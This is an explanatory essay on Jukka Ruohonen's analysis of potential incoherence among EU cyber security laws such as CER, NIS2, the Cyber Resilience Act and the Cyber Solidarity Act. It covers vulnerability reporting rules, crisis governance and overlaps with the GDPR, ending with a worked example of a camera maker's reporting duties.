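# Jukka Ruohonen on incoherence in EU digital and cyber security law

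## The laws involved and what Ruohonen means by incoherency

Jukka Ruohonen is an assistant professor at the University of Southern Denmark. His research interests include software engineering, cyber security, technology policy and the European Union, according to his Internet Policy Review author profile. His *The Incoherency Risk in the EU's New Cyber Security Policies* (2024) is a short critical paper on four recent EU laws. All four aim to improve cyber security in Europe, but he worries that they may work badly together.

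EU law comes in two main forms, regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, while a directive sets a result that each member state passes its own national law to achieve, a step called transposition. Two of the four laws Ruohonen discusses are directives, so each exists in many national versions.

### The laws and the bodies

The 2024 paper is about the first four laws in the table. The others come up in his later work or deal with closely related subjects.

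| Law | Whom it binds | What it protects | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CER directive | Member states, and the organisations they identify as critical | Essential services, against natural and man-made risks | Directive |
| NIS2 directive | Member states, and mostly medium-sized and large organisations in critical sectors | The networks and information systems of those organisations | Directive |
| Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) | Manufacturers and sellers of connected hardware and software | The security of those products | Regulation |
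| Cyber Solidarity Act | EU bodies and participating member states | The EU's joint capacity to detect and answer large attacks | Regulation |
| Cybersecurity Act | ENISA, and firms that seek a security certificate | Trust in certified products and services | Regulation |
| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | People's personal data | Regulation |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Online intermediaries and platforms | Users, against illegal content and related harms | Regulation |
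| AI Act | Providers and professional users of AI systems | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Regulation |

The CER directive, which is paired with NIS2, deals with serious disruption of any kind, from floods to sabotage. The International Energy Agency's summary, *Directive 2022/2557 on the resilience of critical entities*, lists eleven sectors and a deadline of 17 July 2026 for member states to identify their critical entities. Ruohonen says these entities' duties include risk assessments, reports of significant disruptions and background checks on employees.

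The European Union's NIS2, officially *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires organisations to manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents. A critical entity under CER automatically counts as an "essential entity" under NIS2, whatever its size.

The CRA grew out of consumer protection. Ruohonen traces it to products full of vulnerabilities, manufacturers who patch them erratically and buyers who cannot tell good security from bad. The CRA requires manufacturers to build security into their products, supply updates and report any actively exploited vulnerability. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. According to the legislative tracker EU Monitor, the CRA entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in full from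 11 December 2027, with parts applying from June and September 2026.

The Cyber Solidarity Act mostly sets up a shared network for detecting threats across borders and a shared reserve of incident responders whom a member state can call on in a crisis. The 2019 Cybersecurity Act gave the EU its first framework for security certification, as eucrim's *EU Strengthened Cybersecurity with New Legislative Measures* notes. The Commission, the EU's executive, has proposed amending the EU's digital laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) shows how the draft of 19 November 2025 would change CER.

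Several public bodies implement and enforce these laws. Each member state has at least one computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which receives incident reports and helps handle incidents. Each member state also has competent authorities, which supervise organisations and can fine them, and market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with the CRA. At EU level, the cyber security agency ENISA supports and coordinates this work. One network links the national CSIRTs, and another, EU-CyCLONe, links the national authorities that manage large cyber crises. The NIS Cooperation Group handles strategic cooperation between member states.

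Ruohonen names EU-CyCLONe and the Cooperation Group as new bodies that have increased the fragmentation. NIS2 did give EU-CyCLONe its legal basis, but the Cooperation Group dates from the first NIS directive, adopted in 2016, according to the recitals (explanatory preamble) of NIS2.

### Coherency and incoherency

Ruohonen calls a policy coherent when its diverse components work well together. He takes this definition from a study of water supply management, and his two ways of classifying coherency from work on development aid and EU foreign policy, so none of the terms are specific to cyber security. Policy incoherency is the opposite. It includes poor integration, divergence between member states, institutional dysfunction and similar problems. He adds that sound policy-making should be able to avoid such problems at least in part, so a difference that legislators chose on purpose fits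 the definition badly.

One way of sorting coherency goes by whose policies have to fit:

- **Internal coherency** is the fit between the goals and the procedures of a single EU policy. To invent an example, a law that demanded incident reports within a day, on a form that takes a week to fill in, would lack it.
- **Intra-country coherency** is the fit among one member state's own policies, judged by what they jointly contribute to the EU. A government that transposed NIS2 to the letter and then cut the staff of its CSIRT would fail here.
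- **Inter-country coherency** is the fit across several member states. If one country made hospitals report every intrusion and its neighbour only those that stop treatment, nobody could add up the two sets of reports.

The second way to divide coherency, which the paper uses more, is by direction. Vertical coherency is alignment between the EU and the member states. A state that transposes a directive wrongly creates a vertical incoherency, and the Commission can open infringement proceedings against it. Horizontal coherency is uniformity at one level, either between member states or between bodies and sectors. Ruohonen's example is a data breach, which may call for action from the data protection authority, the cyber security authority and the police. These are usually separate organisations, and unclear rules can bring them into conflict.

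The two schemes don't correspond exactly. The same faulty transposition can be vertically incoherent with the EU text and horizontally incoherent with other member states' versions. Ruohonen first treats inter-country coherency as vertical, because of its combined effect on the EU, but a little later uses "inter-country" to explain "horizontal". The labels still help show who has to talk to whom to fix a problem.

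There is little doubt that horizontal incoherency happens. The EU legislators described a case of it in the recitals of NIS2. The first NIS directive had largely let member states decide which organisations it covered and had given them wide discretion over security and reporting duties, which they used in very different ways. Firms working across borders faced extra costs, and weak rules in one country could put others at risk. Legislators arguing for a new law have a reason to make the old one look bad, but they did act on the problem they described by replacing national selection with a common size threshold in NIS2.

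Ruohonen treats high transaction costs as a warning sign of problems with internal coherency. These costs arise in running a policy because the parties lack information, have to monitor and control one another, and need enforcement and administrative support. Ambiguous guidelines on what national bodies should send to EU institutions, or poor technical specifications for sending it, would raise them. Good planning lowers them, as does experience, because the people involved learn over time. High costs in a law's first years are therefore hard to interpret, since they may come from bad design or only from inexperience with a new law.

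### How a policy becomes an institution

His more worrying claim is that if nobody corrects a bad policy in time, a policy incoherency can turn into an institutional incoherency that outlives the policy. Legislators can amend a rule fairly easily, at least in theory, but backing out of an institution is much harder. He uses "institution" to mean a permanent arrangement or an agency, with recruited staff who typically work in a fixed place. His claim draws on research into path dependency, the tendency of early choices to narrow later ones. He applies it to technology too, because some of the new laws include plans for large pan-European systems that would be just as hard to dismantle.

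The first NIS directive supports his point fairly well, though he does not use it for this purpose. Legislators repealed the directive after six years, but the two bodies it had created, the Cooperation Group and the CSIRTs network, continued under NIS2. This persistence can preserve good bodies as well as bad ones, and in the recitals the legislators count these two among the old directive's achievements. Six years is also a long time to replace a rule, if rules are supposed to be the easy part to change.

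### Why "risk"

Ruohonen calls incoherency a *risk* in the title because he is writing about problems that may arise. He finished the paper around May 2024, when the CRA and the Cyber Solidarity Act were still proposals under negotiation, and he warned that the final laws might differ, as they did in places. For example, the adopted Cyber Solidarity Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/38 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), has a network of "cyber hubs" where the proposal had cross-border "security operations centres".

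Ruohonen used interpretive policy analysis, which here meant reading the laws and the literature and reasoning about where problems could arise. He conducted no interviews, estimated no costs and measured no actual harm, and he says a real evaluation has to wait until the member states have been implementing the laws for some time. He expects the four laws to strengthen the EU's cyber security considerably even if the problems appear, and he acknowledges that they may never appear. The nine potential incoherencies he lists are therefore hypotheses. Some are now easier to test because the deadline for naming critical entities has passed and parts of the CRA apply.

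### Overlap, differing definitions, conflict and gaps

For an organisation that has to comply with several laws, "incoherence" can mean four different things, which Ruohonen does not separate in the 2024 paper.

An **overlap** exists where two laws require the same thing. *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang, 2025) found several, including security testing, which both laws require. This overlap may add no burden if one round of tests satisfies both.

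**Differing definitions** are more troublesome. According to the same paper, the CRA and NIS2 have matching deadlines for reporting serious incidents but define those incidents differently. A firm covered by both laws therefore has to assess separately under each one whether it must report an incident.

An outright **conflict** exists where obeying one law means breaking another. For example, a firm could not comply with both laws if one ordered it to delete a log and the other ordered it to keep the same log. Ruohonen and colleagues report no such conflict between the CRA and the GDPR. The closest case they report is a mild tension within the CRA, which engineers can manage. Manufacturers must minimise the points at which an attacker could get in, but they must also provide updates, and an update function is one more such point.

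A **gap** exists where no law covers something that needs a rule. Ruohonen's 2024 examples include the lack of common EU rules for background checks and the absence of firewalls between EU agencies that might receive sensitive information about vulnerabilities.

The differences matter because legislators reduce an overlap by cutting or merging rules but close a gap by adding them. A reader told only that EU cyber security law is "incoherent" therefore can't know whether it needs fewer rules or more.

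### Is coherence worth having?

Ruohonen mostly assumes that duplication is a defect. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, a 2011 study of why the US Congress creates so many overlapping programmes, says most scholars assume the same. The usual complaint is that duplicate programmes waste money and that poorly coordinated ones undermine their shared aims.

The classic dissent is a 1969 essay by the political scientist Martin Landau. It opens with an emergency landing he had lived through, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to make up for a rudder fault. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system", and he thought redundancy made organisations reliable too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a blog post on US defence procurement, quotes his argument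 that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. He also recommended running several competing strategies side by side, since any plan is an experiment and needs something to be compared with. On that view, differing national transpositions are a chance to learn which one works, provided somebody compares the results.

Ruohonen and colleagues cite Landau's essay, but only to show that redundancy is a classical concept. They don't take up his case for it.

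Landau's argument for duplication depends on safeguards failing independently. In that case, if each of two safeguards fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. With *n* such safeguards, each failing with probability *p*, the chance that all fail is *p* to the power *n*. But if the same cause disables two safeguards, the second adds almost nothing. The argument is therefore a better defence of duplicate bodies than of duplicate paperwork. Two crisis networks could back each other up if one can still work when the other has broken down. Two laws that make the same overstretched security team report an attack to two offices offer much less protection, because a team that misses the attack will report it to neither.

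Alpha Architect's *Regulatory Fragmentation Drags Down Efficiency* summarises a 2025 study of US federal regulation by Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, which linked fragmented oversight to higher costs, lower productivity and fewer new firms, especially where agencies failed to coordinate. The finding about coordination fits a position between the two camps. The legal scholars Freeman and Rossi, in a review on the site Jotwell, argue that some overlap between agencies is unavoidable and that merging them would only move the coordination problem inside a larger bureaucracy. If they are right, whether overlapping agencies cooperate matters much more than how many there are.

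Yunita, Biermann, Kim and colleagues (2022) raise a different, political objection in *The (anti-)politics of policy coherence for sustainable development in the Netherlands*. Using documents and interviews, they found that Dutch officials trying to make policies consistent relied on seemingly neutral arrangements and "win-win" language. This made the policies look coherent but pushed aside the political question of what they were supposed to sustain. Brand, Furness and Keijzer (2021), in *Promoting Policy Coherence within the 2030 Agenda Framework*, go further and doubt that coherence is attainable, or that pursuing it makes the Agenda's goals more likely to be met.

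Both works concern sustainable development, but the objection applies here too. NIS2 expressly lets member states adopt stricter rules than its own and withhold information whose disclosure would harm their essential security interests. Legislators chose to include both provisions, and both produce divergence. Calling the result incoherent means taking a side on how much power over security national governments should keep.

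Citing Yunita and colleagues, Ruohonen concedes that his paper to some extent shares coherency research's habit of rationalising procedures and institutions while overlooking political and economic trade-offs and struggles. He suggests investigating which states, companies and other interests lobbied for which provisions. Without that work, it is hard to tell which of the incoherencies he identifies are oversights that better drafting would have prevented and which are compromises needed to get 27 governments to agree.

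## Nine places where the cyber security laws may work badly together

Of the nine potential incoherencies in Ruohonen's 2024 paper, four concern differences between countries, sectors and products. The other five concern the bodies that run the system and how far they trust one another.

| Potential incoherency | Main laws | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven transposition | CER, NIS2 | Horizontal |
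| Background checks without common rules | CER | Horizontal |
| Lists of critical entities that don't match | CER, NIS2 | Horizontal |
| Uneven treatment of sectors and products | CER, NIS2, CRA | Horizontal |
| A new crisis network beside the CSIRT network | NIS2 | Horizontal |
| Distrust and duplication around the cyber reserve | Cyber Solidarity Act | Both |
| Cross-border security operations centres | Cyber Solidarity Act | Mainly vertical |
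| Vulnerability reports that reach ENISA | CRA | Vertical |
| Complex EU-level administration | All four | Both |

### Differences between countries and sectors

Ruohonen expected the national versions of CER and NIS2 to differ, but the first problem was that many were late. Few member states met the NIS2 deadline of October 2024, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. The Commission sent formal notices to Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands that November and reasoned opinions, the last step before court, in May 2025, as Cork Safety Alerts reported in *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*. In July 2026 it took all four to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for a lump sum and daily penalties. Most other states had complied by then. Ireland still had not in late August, according to the professional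 services firm Aon, cited in The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026).

The Commission also sued Bulgaria, Spain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden on 29 April 2026 for failing to transpose CER, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU*. Spain, France and the Netherlands therefore face cases over both directives.

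These cases confirm a slightly different transposition problem from the one Ruohonen listed first. A missing national law is a vertical mismatch, and the Commission has a remedy for it. Ruohonen was worried about valid national laws that differ from country to country, and lawsuits over missing laws don't measure how much the existing ones differ.

*Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026) gives a small example of the extra work such differences cause. It is a case study of a large European manufacturer preparing for NIS2. National laws set the actual duties, so the team worked from the directive as a common base. They also had to consider practices that NIS2 only advises member states to promote, because a national legislature might make them mandatory. A company with sites in several countries would have to check each national law to find out where that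 had happened.

The lack of common EU rules for CER's background checks raises a similar difficulty. The police or an intelligence agency usually does the checking, while incident reports under NIS2 usually go to a different organisation, so two authorities that rarely work together would each have only part of the information about a suspected insider attack. Checks are also harder at multinational companies, because a national authority has no power to carry them out abroad. An engineer cleared in one country might need a new check to work at the same company's plant in another. Ruohonen's reasoning is plausible, but he gives no example of these problems occurring.

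He also worries about the lists of critical entities. Both directives require member states to identify organisations, and both require risk assessments. If the lists diverge, some organisations could escape background checks while others assess the same risks twice. In *A Systematic Literature Review on the NIS2 Directive*, also from 2024, Ruohonen calls the two directives "Siamese twins" that operate with the same critical entities.

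That overstates how closely the two lists should match. CER covers only organisations that a member state has singled out, so the NIS2 list should be longer, but it needs to include every CER entity. The NIS2 lists were due in April 2025 and the CER lists only in July 2026, so authorities may have to revise their NIS2 list after finishing their CER list. The seven states that the Commission sued in April 2026 had less than three months left to name their critical entities and still had no complete law for doing so.

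For his literature review, Ruohonen searched six academic publishers' databases and found 37 peer-reviewed publications that discussed NIS2 in more than three sentences. Only five discussed it together with CER, and one of those was his own paper on incoherency. Eight discussed it with the CRA, although the CRA has a quite different legal background in product safety. The count shows that scholars had neglected the pairing of NIS2 and CER, but it isn't evidence that national authorities had. Most of the publications also date from 2024, before anyone could study the laws in practice.

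The last worry in this group is uneven treatment. Sectors outside the two directives may get less attention and money for security. Under the CRA, manufacturers can assess most products themselves, while products classed as critical need an outside audit, so ordinary products will presumably get less scrutiny. Ruohonen thinks the burden could also fall unevenly across the EU, because some countries' technology industries make more of the closely regulated products than others do.

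He also makes the opposite criticism, that the directives call too many sectors critical. According to the literature review, if almost everything is critical, the word no longer helps an authority decide what to protect first. The two criticisms would need opposite remedies, and he doesn't choose between them. Some unevenness is deliberate, since a faulty controller in a power station can do more harm than a faulty toy.

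### Who would lead in a crisis

Ruohonen feared that EU-CyCLONe, the network of national crisis authorities, would duplicate the older network of CSIRTs. The EU had built its cyber security framework on the CSIRTs, with ENISA coordinating them. He expected bureaucratic conflicts, which might begin with recruitment as several bodies tried to hire the same specialists. He also thought it unclear who would lead the response to a serious attack on the whole EU, and suggested that the Commission might have to step in.

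A year later, Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti (2025), in *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management*, looked for an answer in the laws and official plans. They conclude that the EU equates a cyber crisis with a "large-scale" incident, one that exceeds a single member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two. They say that even the 2023 attacks on Danish energy companies were not a crisis by this definition, although the attackers broke into more than twenty companies through a flaw in a firewall product and the Danish authorities raised the sector's threat level to very high.

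If an incident did reach the threshold, the response would start with a company's report to its national CSIRT. After an initial assessment, the member state holding the rotating presidency of the Council, where national governments meet, would consult the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief and then decide whether to activate the EU's crisis arrangements. Coordination would begin in earnest only after further preparations and meetings.

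It is fairly clear who makes the political decision, but much less clear who supplies the technical analysis behind it. The official documents mention the EU's diplomatic service, the Commission, ENISA, the two networks, Europol, the EU institutions' own CSIRT and the EU's intelligence and satellite bodies. Ruohonen and colleagues couldn't establish from these documents how the analysis would work or what consequences a false alarm would have. They also knew of no pan-European cyber crisis so far, so nobody has seen whether the arrangements work.

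The complaint about leadership is stronger than the one about duplication. Under NIS2, EU-CyCLONe manages large-scale incidents and supports political decisions, while CSIRTs handle incidents of every size, most of which never become political. Because the two networks have different jobs, they can work well together. It is harder to defend an arrangement in which nine or ten bodies might each wait for another's analysis during a crisis, especially when the laws give companies only 24 hours to send their first warning.

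The Danish case also supports Ruohonen's view that the four laws probably strengthen European security overall. An update for the firewall existed, but the companies hadn't installed it. According to the crisis paper, the CRA's requirement of security updates, preferably automatic ones, would have prevented the attack.

### Sharing responders and threat data

Two of the worries concern the Cyber Solidarity Act as the Commission first proposed it. A member state has to ask at EU level for help from the Act's reserve of incident responders, and a government that distrusts ENISA or the Commission might not ask. It might also not ask if the responders came from a non-EU country it distrusted, since the proposal allowed such countries to contribute. The proposal set no strict deadline for deciding on a request, so help could arrive too late, particularly if several countries asked at once.

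Ruohonen also couldn't tell how the reserve would fit with similar NATO initiatives. The obvious risk is duplicated effort. He saw a deeper risk that the line between civilian and military responses to cyber attacks would blur, though the EU has so far treated them as separate policy areas. He admitted that it is hard to judge how realistic these scenarios are.

The second worry is about security operations centres, which monitor networks for signs of attack. The proposal would link national centres into cross-border ones and eventually into a "European cyber shield". Ruohonen found little in it on how EU agencies should share data with the national centres. The data can be sensitive enough to affect national security, so governments that distrust each other may refuse to connect their centres. He doubted that EU funding would fully overcome this. Joining systems that countries built separately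 is also technically hard.

The proposal strongly promoted using AI to analyse the shared data, but some participants in the negotiations doubted that the technology was mature enough. That objection is now the most dated, because it concerned the AI of 2023 and 2024 and today's systems are far more capable. But better AI doesn't give governments a reason to trust each other with their data, and it can't analyse data that a country declines to share.

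The adopted Act, as the crisis paper describes it, settles some of these points. Countries pool their national systems in its cyber hubs voluntarily, so no government has to share data with a neighbour it distrusts, but the network may have gaps where trust is weakest. The national systems can include ones run by private companies, which partly addresses Ruohonen's complaint that the original proposal left out cooperation with the private sector. The Act also lets some non-EU countries that take part in the EU's Digital Europe funding programme request help from the reserve, which could make his scenario of several simultaneous requests a little more likely.

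### Reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities

The most heated dispute was over the CRA's duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. Such a report is useful to attackers as well as defenders, because it describes a weakness that is already being exploited and may have no patch. Under the Commission's proposal, manufacturers would have reported to ENISA, which would have informed the national CSIRTs. Some member states and companies feared that sensitive details would spread across the whole EU. Ruohonen suspected that they worried less about ENISA than about the many other bodies that would receive the details from it. Manufacturers also had reason to hesitate because they trust the national CSIRT in some countries but not in others.

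The final law gives the national CSIRTs more control. A manufacturer files one report on a platform that ENISA maintains. The report goes to ENISA and to one national CSIRT, usually the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), that CSIRT then passes the report without delay to the CSIRTs in other member states where the product is available. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) point out in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* that this could mean every member state for software sold online. Market surveillance authorities, which range from product safety offices to customs, may also need to know.

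The compromise is in Article 16(2) of the CRA, which lets the first CSIRT hold information back in exceptional circumstances. Ruohonen and Timmers list three conditions:

- A malicious actor is exploiting the vulnerability, and no other member state is affected.
- Immediate reporting would harm a member state's essential interests.
- Reporting would itself create an imminent and high security risk.

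They thought these conditions "so loose that most cases could be delayed in principle". The second condition seems especially loose, because governments are used to deciding for themselves what their essential interests are.

The later *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) shows that Article 16(2) contains two separate exceptions. The three conditions govern what can be kept from ENISA, while delays in informing other CSIRTs need "cybersecurity-related grounds", which the regulation specifies.

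The rules on delays between CSIRTs are now fairly tight. To delay sharing a report because it is sensitive, the first CSIRT must find that the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits and that limits on further distribution wouldn't be enough. One of four situations must also apply: the manufacturer expects a fix within 72 hours, the report contains enough detail to build an attack, a partial report is enough for other countries to protect themselves, or the CSIRT is mediating a confidential disclosure between a researcher and a manufacturer. If the expected fix doesn't appear within 72 hours, the CSIRT can no longer rely on that ground. A delay based on attack detail has no such limit and can last until a fix or other protective measure is available.

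Another provision nearly writes distrust between member states into law. A CSIRT may withhold a report from a particular counterpart if it has sufficient reason to believe that the counterpart can't keep the information confidential. It may keep withholding the report until the counterpart provides evidence that it has corrected the shortcomings. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but the countries with the weakest teams, which may need the warning most, could be the last to get it.

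The three conditions for ENISA are as loose as Ruohonen and Timmers found, but their effect is limited because they apply only to the fuller notification due within 72 hours. Even when they are invoked, ENISA learns that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the attack and that someone has invoked security grounds. A CSIRT that interpreted the conditions too broadly could therefore withhold the details, but ENISA would still know there was a problem.

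Reporting became mandatory on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. The platform was running by 14 September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). There seem to be no public figures yet on how many reports have arrived or how often CSIRTs have delayed them, so nobody outside the system can tell whether the fear of leaks or the fear of excessive secrecy was better founded.

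Underreporting may be a bigger problem than leaked reports. The duty to report depends on "reliable evidence" of exploitation, and Ruohonen and Timmers ask whose evidence counts. A manufacturer that judges only its own evidence may report too little, although it risks a penalty if an authority later finds proof that it should have reported. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) adds that a company can find a flaw, rate it and postpone the repair without any CRA duty to report it until somebody else exploits it. The CRA's duty to fix flaws doesn't apply until December 2027. Because companies don't have to report these unexploited flaws, many stay off the platform, where they might leak, but the authorities don't learn about them either.

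### Many agencies and few barriers between them

Ruohonen's final worry is the complexity of the EU's own administration. A member state may struggle to present one position to so many bodies, and the division of work among them is not always clear. Funding is also split among one EU programme for deploying security technology, another for research, and a military scheme with rather similar goals. Drawing on his argument about institutions, he fears that bureaucratic inertia could make this fragmentation permanent.

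Ruohonen points to evaluations that found EU agencies share cyber security information poorly with one another, but he also fears that vulnerability reports could pass too easily from ENISA to Europol's cyber crime centre or to the EU's intelligence analysts, who might want to use the flaws rather than see them fixed. None of the four laws sets up clear firewalls between the agencies. Both complaints can be right, since an agency may be slow to pass on routine warnings and still be tempted to use a valuable secret. The Commission's 2026 regulation doesn't settle the matter, because it deals with sharing among national CSIRTs and has no rules on what ENISA may pass to other EU agencies.

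The European vulnerability database, which NIS2 created and ENISA runs, offers some evidence of how these bodies work in practice. In *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database*, Ruohonen (2026) examined 1,510 actively exploited vulnerabilities and 1,291 that ENISA or a national CSIRT had coordinated, meaning that it had helped to report the flaw to the manufacturer and disclose it to the public in an orderly way. Spain's authority had handled more of the coordinated vulnerabilities than all the other national authorities combined. Poland came second, Finland and Slovakia had handled a few, and the remaining countries didn't appear. ENISA's share was about 2.1%. European coordination had still grown quickly since its first entries in late 2024.

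The two sets had no vulnerability in common. Ruohonen takes this as a sign that the European bodies had not been active in assessing whether flaws were under attack, which is close to the work that the CRA has required of them since September. The database is an imperfect measure because it credits whoever assigned a vulnerability its identification number, so a CSIRT that helped would get no credit if a manufacturer assigned the number. The study also predates the reporting platform, which Ruohonen thinks may give ENISA a larger role.

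Even so, a country can evidently do much of the practical work before its parliament passes the law. Spain is the most active country in the database, yet it is one of the three that the Commission has taken to court over both NIS2 and CER. It is also possible that a country that transposed NIS2 on time has coordinated no vulnerabilities.

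## Overlaps, differing definitions and gaps in the legal texts

Most of the nine worries are about governments and EU agencies. A company subject to several of the laws also needs their wording to be consistent. Ruohonen studied this in two papers from 2025, each with different co-authors. One compares the CRA with the GDPR, and the other compares how five laws describe risk.

### What the CRA adds to the GDPR

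For their mapping, Ruohonen and colleagues imagined a product that processes personal data and already meets the GDPR's security requirements. They first listed the requirements that the GDPR and the CRA share (the intersection), then those found only in the CRA (the remainder), which create extra work for the product's maker. They used only the CRA's "essential" requirements, a mostly technical list that almost every connected product must meet, and the parts of the GDPR that overlap with that list.

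They found five shared areas.

| Shared area | GDPR | CRA |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Covers personal data | Covers all data, and also protects commands, programs and settings from tampering |
| Data minimisation | Collect only the personal data a purpose needs | The same rule for any data |
| Traceability | Keep track of what happens to personal data | Record relevant activity inside the product, such as access to data and functions |
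| Erasure | People can often have their personal data deleted | Users can permanently remove all data and settings |
| Security testing | Regularly test technical and organisational measures | Regularly test and review the product |

Ruohonen thinks the CRA repeats these rules because it also covers non-personal data, so in most cases it could not simply refer to the GDPR.

However, laws that cover the same subject don't always impose the same duty. A factory reset that wipes a camera would go a long way towards meeting the CRA's erasure requirement, but it wouldn't delete recordings from the company's servers, which is the usual kind of erasure request under the GDPR. The company may therefore need more than one way of deleting data to comply with both laws, though it can use the same security tests for both.

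Under the remaining seven requirements, manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, supply security patches, typically for at least five years, and leave attackers as few ways in as possible. They must also build in techniques that make flaws harder to exploit, list the product's components in a "software bill of materials", and have a policy for handling vulnerabilities that outsiders report.

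The CRA's requirement that products limit the harm they do to the availability of other devices and networks could arguably count as an eighth. It is aimed at problems like the Mirai botnet, which attackers built from hijacked household devices. The paper calls this requirement new but discusses it under the shared heading of availability.

Besides the mild tension between providing updates and limiting the attack surface, Ruohonen and his co-authors note a tension between data minimisation and logging, because a detailed record of who used a device, and when, is itself a collection of data. Engineers can handle this by logging only security events and deleting the logs after a set time. The CRA also lets users opt out of the logging.

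Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that the new requirements are sensible and don't seem overly burdensome to design and implement, though they expect some trouble in sectors with specialised products. Industrial control systems, for example, often lack strong authentication and regular updates, and a faulty update to one could do serious damage. This conclusion deserves less weight than the two lists because they deliberately left design and implementation out of their analysis and estimated no costs. A small manufacturer might find each of the seven items manageable and still struggle to do them all by December 2027.

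### How five laws describe risk

*Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski, 2025) covers the Cybersecurity Act, the GDPR, the CRA, CER and NIS2. It classifies the concept of risk in each law along six dimensions, based on selected provisions.

| Dimension | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Assets and systems in the GDPR, CRA and NIS2; assets in CER; threats and systems in the Cybersecurity Act |
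| Hazards | Man-made only, except in CER |
| Probability | All five treat risk as probability combined with impact |
| Acceptable or residual risk | None of the five addresses it |
| Kind of security | Technical in all but CER; organisational in all but the Cybersecurity Act; human in CER and NIS2; national in CER |
| Stage | Development in all but CER; operation in all but the Cybersecurity Act |

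An acceptable risk is one that the people responsible for a system understand and tolerate. A residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. "Human" security covers measures such as staff training and background checks.

The paper finds overall convergence, which it defines loosely as many or most of the laws falling into the same categories. According to the paper, the five laws together cover all four kinds of security but differ in what they protect: the GDPR protects people, the CRA and the Cybersecurity Act protect products and their users, and the two directives protect critical infrastructure.

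The shared formula of probability and impact is their best evidence, but the GDPR and the CRA count different things as impact. Under the GDPR, impact means harm to people's rights and freedoms, while the CRA's definition refers to the size of a "loss or disruption". If a flaw lets a stranger watch a family's living room but disrupts nothing, a company might rate the risk high in its GDPR assessment and lower in its CRA one.

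The range of security types the laws cover is weaker evidence, because that range can be wide when each law does a different job. Only CER deals with national security, and only CER and NIS2 deal with human security, so by the paper's own test the laws don't converge on either.

The argument is least convincing on acceptable and residual risk. Because all five laws leave the subject out, the paper suggests that the gap can be interpreted as convergence. By that reasoning, any topic missing from all five would make them look more alike. The omission also leaves whoever enforces each law to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a camera maker reduces the yearly chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%. A data protection authority might find 1% too high for footage of people's homes, while a market surveillance authority accepts it. The company would then face two standards that appear in neither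 law. A gap in all five texts can therefore produce the horizontal incoherency that Ruohonen warned about in 2024.

The gap may also be narrower than the classification suggests. The method was to count implicit acknowledgements of residual risk as well as explicit ones. The GDPR allows organisations to consider cost when choosing security measures, which makes little sense unless some risk may remain. The laws seem to lack a stated threshold for that remaining risk.

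The result on natural hazards needs a correction too. The paper classifies NIS2 as covering only man-made risks, although it notes that Article 21 of the directive requires an "all-hazards approach". Recital 79 includes fire and flood among those hazards, so organisations under NIS2 have to consider natural hazards to their systems. CER is still the only one of the five that deals with natural hazards to essential services in general.

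### Reporting a hacked camera

The differences matter most when a company has to work out whom to tell after a security incident. For example, a medium-sized company might make home security cameras and store its customers' recordings on its own servers. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its engineers establish that attackers have used a flaw in the cameras to steal footage. All three laws below probably cover the company, since NIS2 applies to medium-sized makers of electronic and optical products.

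| | CRA | NIS2 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Actively exploited vulnerability | Significant incident | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. (24 hours) | Early warning | Early warning | Nothing due |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. (72 hours) | Fuller notification | Fuller notification | Notification |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigating measure becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification | No separate final report |
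| Authority | National CSIRT and ENISA, through one platform | National CSIRT or competent authority | Data protection authority |
| Others to inform | Affected users and, where appropriate, all users | Where appropriate, customers whose service is likely to suffer | People facing a high risk |

A company may therefore have to file up to seven reports about one theft: three under the CRA, three under NIS2 and one under the GDPR. The real number may be lower, because the CRA waives a later report if the company has already provided the information. The Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and require notification only for high-risk breaches. *EU Cyber Regulation, Part I* (Aholainen, Salmi-Pekkala and Hård af Segerstad, 2026) reports that the Commission had also presented two proposals to amend NIS2 by March 2026.

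Which reports the company must file depends largely on where the footage was stored. If recordings stay on a memory card in the customer's home and the company has no access to them, the company probably isn't responsible for that data under the GDPR, and the theft might not count as an incident in its own services under NIS2. The CRA report would then be the only one clearly required.

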